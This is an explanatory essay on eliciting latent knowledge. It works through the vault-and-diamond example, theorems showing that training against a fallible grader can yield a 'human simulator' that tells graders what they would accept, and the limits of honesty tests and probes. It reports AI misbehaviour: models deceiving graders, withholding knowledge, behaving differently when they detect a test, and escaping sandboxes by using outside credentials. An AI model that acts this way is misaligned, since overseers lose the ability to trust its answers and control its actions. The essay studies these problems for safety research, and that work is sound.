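Suppose a diamond is in a vault whose sensors and machinery are too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera will show next if the system takes a given sequence of actions. People have rated footage of this kind, and a model has learned to predict their ratings. The system searches for actions that lead to highly rated footage. Some of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. They may trap a thief, replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and in each case the footage looks exactly the same, showing what appears to be the diamond on its pedestal.

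The predictor presumably represents the difference. If it correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond because a thief has tampered with it, its calculation must include the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine adding a second output to the same network, the reporter, which answers questions in ordinary language. The owner could then prevent a theft without understanding it, by asking whether the diamond would still be in the room and dropping any plan for which the answer was no.

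She trains the reporter on easy cases, in which a weaker system runs the vault and people can tell what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would do well on these cases. A **direct translator** puts into words what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. A **human simulator** reports what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions alone.

| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
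|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief covers the lens with a crooked photograph | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The reporters agree whenever people reach the right conclusion and the predictor has the facts right. They therefore have the same training loss and give the same answers on every question that people can check. They differ only in the last row, which the owner cannot use because she would label it "safe" herself.

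A human simulator estimates what the grader would say, just as a next-token predictor estimates what an author would write. If the grader has read only one of the three specialists' papers, she will mark "more research is needed" as correct, and a human simulator will give that answer even if the network has combined all three findings.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could stop working soon after systems overtake people. Training that produces the human simulator is one such case, but they don't claim that it would happen.

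### Two theorems about graders

Friedl and colleagues modeled the problem mathematically. A system observes some data o, is asked about a variable Y, and answers D. An evaluator, which may be a person or a program, makes its own best guess, E. The system gets a reward of 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. The developers train it under a set S of conditions, such as kinds of weather or computer code. A system is **robustly capable** on S if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every condition σ in S.

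Write argmax for the value y that makes a probability largest. The system's best guess about the truth, which is its honest answer, is argmax P(Y = y | o). The answer most likely to earn the reward is argmax P(E = y | o). An evaluator makes **learnable mistakes** if these differ somewhere in training, that is, if for some question and some σ in S

argmax P_σ(E = y | o) ≠ argmax P_σ(Y = y | o).

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest (Theorem 5.1). On the questions the evaluator gets wrong, the system gives the answer the evaluator would reward. They call such a system an evaluation simulator, or a human simulator when the evaluator is a person. The proof takes only a few lines, since the system earns its reward by matching the evaluator's judgment. To show that the system isn't simply mistaken,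 they rely on an earlier result that a sufficiently capable system must have an accurate model of its environment. This result holds for almost all environments in which the best answer changes when the facts change and the answer influences nothing except the reward. The last condition is more realistic for a system that only answers questions than for one whose answers decide what people do next.

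Theorem 5.2 covers a better evaluator. Suppose it makes no such mistakes under any σ in S, but does make them under some condition σ̃ outside S:

argmax P_σ(E = y | o) = argmax P_σ(Y = y | o) for every σ in S,

argmax P_σ̃(E = y | o) ≠ argmax P_σ̃(Y = y | o).

If the training method is indifferent between all systems that are robustly capable on S, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. Friedl and colleagues prove this by comparing a system that aims to state the truth with one that aims to match the evaluator. The two systems give different answers under σ̃, but under every training condition the same answers are best for both aims. Both systems therefore earn the full reward, and an indifferent method could return either.

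Their example is a system trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 short programs (an invented number).

| The engineer's labels | Expected score of an honest system | Expected score of a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on all 20 programs with a certain memory fault, right on the other 980 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Wrong on a random 2% of programs | 980 | 980 |
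| Right on every program | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the top row the mistakes are learnable because they occur on programs with a recognisable fault. A system that correctly labels those 20 programs "incorrect" loses 20 points, so Theorem 5.1 applies. In the middle row the mistakes are unpredictable. The engineer's most likely label for any given program is still the correct one, so a simulator gives the same answers as an honest system. Theorem 5.2 applies to the bottom row. If someone submits a program after training with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest system labels it "incorrect" and the simulator labels it "correct". The thousand training labels were all correct, so training did not favour either system.

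The middle row qualifies the common claim, made by Christiano and colleagues, that training will prefer the human simulator if the human ever makes a mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates this claim with a single wrong label in a long list. In the analysis by Friedl and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether the system can predict the mistake. This qualification may not help much in practice, because people's mistakes often follow a pattern. For example, whole populations share the superstition about mirrors.

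### What the theorems assume

Rewarding correct answers is a reasonable way to encourage honesty when the check is infallible. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If he is rewarded for each call that a perfect video review later confirms, he does best by always giving his best guess, even though some guesses will be wrong. Statisticians have also devised payment rules under which a forecaster earns most by stating her real probabilities. But such a rule needs the outcome as an input, so nobody could use it to score claims about sunshine that went unrecorded. It also depends on paying for each forecast, whereas a user wants honest answers even when there is no payment.

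Under Theorem 5.2, training "may" produce a simulator, but the theorem gives no probability. The result depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define partly by what the developers know. A method is indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could output either. The conclusion therefore stays close to the premise. If the rewards cannot separate an honest system from a simulator, and the developers know of nothing else in the training that does, then they cannot rule out the simulator. Real training methods are probably not perfectly indifferent, because training reaches some solutions more easily than others, but nobody has shown whether it reaches an honest system or a simulator more easily.

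The theorem assumes that feedback depends only on what the system does, that the training method is not known to favor some equally capable systems over others, and that the evaluator errs somewhere outside the training conditions. A proposal can guarantee honesty only if it removes at least one of these assumptions.

A Lean proof checker is almost never wrong about whether a proof is valid, so using one nearly eliminates the evaluator's errors. For questions that have no such checker, Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to improve the human evaluator.

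- One person could run the vault herself, try to fool the observers, and then label the result. If the software has 100 weaknesses, she might exploit number 9 while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the observer would then get the wrong answer. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100, would get the right one. It would still miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to humans.
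- AI assistants could teach people what the system has learned. However, training a network may be a much cheaper way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than explaining them. A network that predicts how proteins fold, for instance, may cost far less than one that can also say why. For the same computing budget, the system could then know things that even people with assistants do not.
- A program could search for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions, and people could adopt them. The picture that predicts best might have no place for diamonds, and they would then have no way to use it to say whether the diamond was in the room.

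Each of these would move some questions from uncheckable to checkable. The theorem would still apply to whatever was left over.

### Giving the training a preference

The other proposals leave the evaluator unchanged and try to make training more likely to produce an honest system. One is to penalise complexity, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a person. But translation becomes more complicated as the predictor does, while a model of how people reason stays the same size. If the predictor represents a room as atoms, a reporter has to work up through several layers of description to count the people there. Translation may eventually become more complicated than simulation, and the penalty would then favour the simulator. Anyone who relies on simplicity has to show that translation is simpler for the system in question, which is the hypothesis that Burns and his commenter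 disputed.

Christiano and colleagues find a penalty on computing time more promising. A human simulator has to redo a person's reasoning for every question, whereas a translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. That advantage could persist as predictors grow, but only if the training questions are hard enough that simulation takes a lot of computation and people can still label them correctly. It isn't clear that such a set of questions exists.

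One could also penalise a reporter for waiting until the predictor has finished. The predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it works out the final footage, which a human simulator needs. Christiano and colleagues give the counterexample of a thief who tampers with the camera first and then steals the diamond only if he can do so without leaving any sign. Once he has tampered with the camera, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not he steals it, so their belief is settled before the diamond's fate is. A reporter that saves time by answering as soon as either is settled will say that the diamond is safe, even if the thief then steals it.

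The Alignment Research Center, where the three worked, later held a contest for better ideas, which received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. One winner suggested penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. In one example, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the undisturbed room. He takes one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. A direct translator would describe the ninth and tenth attempts in almost the same way, while a human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing in the room has changed. But the penalty might also catch an honest translator, because a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" into one of them would change the predictor's state only slightly but greatly change what it means,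 so the honest translator's answers would jump too.

Another group of proposals would compare the reporter's internal workings with those of a model known to predict human behaviour, and penalise any resemblance. This drops the condition that feedback depends only on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues also recommend research on feedback from inside the network. The Alignment Research Center objects to the comparison because a human simulator could exist in a scrambled form that nobody could recognise or adapt to another purpose. If simulation is much simpler than translation, even a scrambled simulator may be simpler than translation, and training could settle on it. Anyone proposing to use internals would therefore have to show that the state being read tracks the truth rather than the grader's opinion, and that it still does so after the network has trained against the reading.

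These objections describe cases that are possible but may be rare, so none of them shows that a proposal would fail in practice. The contest gave prizes to proposals that survived every counterexample the organisers had already listed, but the organisers then found new counterexamples to those proposals.

Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that are not agents, such as Scientist AI. This seems only partly true, because Scientist AI is trained without a grader and its prior favors some explanations over others. The theorem would matter in cases where the prior favored neither "X is true" nor "informed people accept X" over the other.

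### Three thousand correct answers

A developer might hope to replace proof with a very large test. Suppose people draw 3,000 questions at random from those they can check, and the system gets all of them right. If its true error rate on such questions were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce a perfect score less than one time in twenty. This is a good guarantee for further questions drawn in the same way.

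Suppose the system then answers 10,000 questions, of which people can check 9,900. The bound allows roughly ten errors among those 9,900 but does not limit errors among the other 100. If people's beliefs are right on 60 of those 100, a perfect human simulator gets 40 wrong.

A larger test wouldn't help distinguish an honest system from a human simulator. If people would also have answered the questions correctly, both are equally likely to pass, so even three million correct answers wouldn't change their relative odds. Those answers would be evidence against the system being careless or badly informed.

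The developer could widen the test by having engineers hide harmful flaws in 3,000 plans and asking the system about each plan. If the system reported every flaw, that would put an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate at which it misses the kinds of flaws engineers think of. This test has the same limit as the vault owner's idea of having a person play the thief, because engineers cannot plant a flaw that no engineer would understand.

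### Plans that look good

People may be unable to check whether a plan hides a harm. This question comes up most often with powerful systems, because people would want such a system to propose plans they could not have devised themselves. Searching for highly rated plans makes the problem worse because it changes which plans people see.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 5,000 possible plans for the vault really protects the diamond, and one in 10,000 lets a thief leave a perfect fake. All the others visibly fail. If an inspector who can detect any fake examines 3,000 random plans, there is a 74% chance that she finds no fakes. She might correctly conclude that fakes are very rare among random plans. But the system keeps only the plans after which the camera shows a diamond, and a third of these leave a fake.

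A direct translator would let the owner reject that third, but a human simulator would call all the remaining plans safe, including that third, as she would. In this example, either kind of reporter is right about more than 99.9% of random plans, so a high score on them would be almost no evidence of how accurate the reporter is on the plans she was about to use.

Christiano and colleagues also point out that adding cameras only makes forgery harder. The owner would keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system, an arrangement they regard as unstable even if it works for a while.

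### How one developer measures honesty

AI companies publish their safety tests in documents called system cards. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three things the company means by honesty: asserting only what the model believes to be true, expressing the right amount of uncertainty, and not creating false impressions. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) describes the measures used for another Anthropic model.

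| What the test measures | What the grader must know |
|---|---|
| Whether the model gives accurate facts or admits that it doesn't know | The correct facts |
| Whether it invents the contents of a file or pretends to have a tool | What the file contains and which tools exist |
| Whether it tells users when they are wrong | That the user's claim is false |
| Whether it contradicts its own stated belief under pressure, a test called MASK | What the model says without the pressure |

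Neither account describes a test whose answers were unknown to the graders. Such a test is hard to imagine for the measures in the first three rows, because someone needs the right answer to mark the model's. MASK instead compares what a model says under pressure with what it says without pressure, so in principle researchers could use it on open questions. However, it treats the answer given without pressure as what the model believes. A human simulator that always gave the answer its graders would accept could say the same thing in both cases and score perfectly.

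Tests that reward a model for admitting ignorance address a real fault, but they could also train it to withhold superhuman knowledge. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a deeplearning.ai article, Claude Fable 5 came first in a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience but only fifteenth on a measure of how often models admit ignorance instead of answering wrongly. Entrepreneur's *The New Claude Opus 4.8 Just Dropped* reports that Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 to be better at flagging what it doesn't know. But on a question that no human has settled, a grader would probably take "nobody knows" for honesty. If the model has the evidence to settle the question, that answer is dishonest, and the test would reward it.

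This limit applies to any company, however careful, because anyone who grades answers needs something to grade them against. The tests are still informative about the faults they cover, such as inventing the contents of a file, which users encounter every day.

### Guarantees from tests, internals and training

Tests of behaviour produce numbers that outsiders can repeat. For example, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 situations inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computer environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the situations, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The graders could see whether a model had done this, so the improvement is in behaviour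 that can be checked.

Even there, the statistical bound holds only if test questions resemble later ones, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 produced text about possibly being in a test significantly more often than earlier models had. By November, according to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did so more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic said made their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Evidence from tests can also quickly become less convincing. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said its uncertainty had increased after incidents discovered in cybersecurity evaluations. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", a judgement that combines many kinds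 of evidence and could not be derived from an error rate.

Reading a model's internals could in principle expose a lie about a question that no human can settle, which no test of its answers can do. If a model says a diamond is safe, but a reliable truth probe of its internal state indicates that the diamond was stolen, a researcher can catch the lie without knowing where the diamond is. However, she lacks a reason to consider the probe reliable on such questions. Existing probes can distinguish truth from the opinion of a weak source, but no experiment has yet distinguished it from the opinion of the best source available to the model.

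She could at least measure how much evidence a reading provides by deliberately training some simulators. Friedl and colleagues suggest testing methods on models that have hidden knowledge. Suppose 90% of models trained to be honest about a withheld measurement pass a certain internal check, as do 30% of models trained to simulate a grader who never saw it. Passing the check then multiplies the odds of honesty by three, so someone who began at 50:50 moves to 75%. The three thousand correct answers had left those odds unchanged. But the factor of three comes from deliberately trained simulators, and one that arose in ordinary training might be harder to detect.

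A guarantee from the design of the training would cover every question, including those nobody will ever check, because it concerns how the system comes to give its answers. Unlike the statistical evidence from a test, it would ensure honest answers if its premises hold. But the premises of existing designs concern unlimited data or the kind of solution that networks prefer, and the checked answers might not reveal that a premise is wrong. The natural way to test such premises would be to examine the internals of trained systems. For example, a developer who expects a simplicity penalty to produce translators could train many small systems with and without the penalty, on questions whose answers she has withheld from the graders, and count the simulators in each group.

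Until one of these guarantees is available, the vault's owner could limit herself to plans she understands. Christiano and colleagues consider this option, but they expect that if plans nobody can understand work much better, somebody will have a strong incentive to use them.
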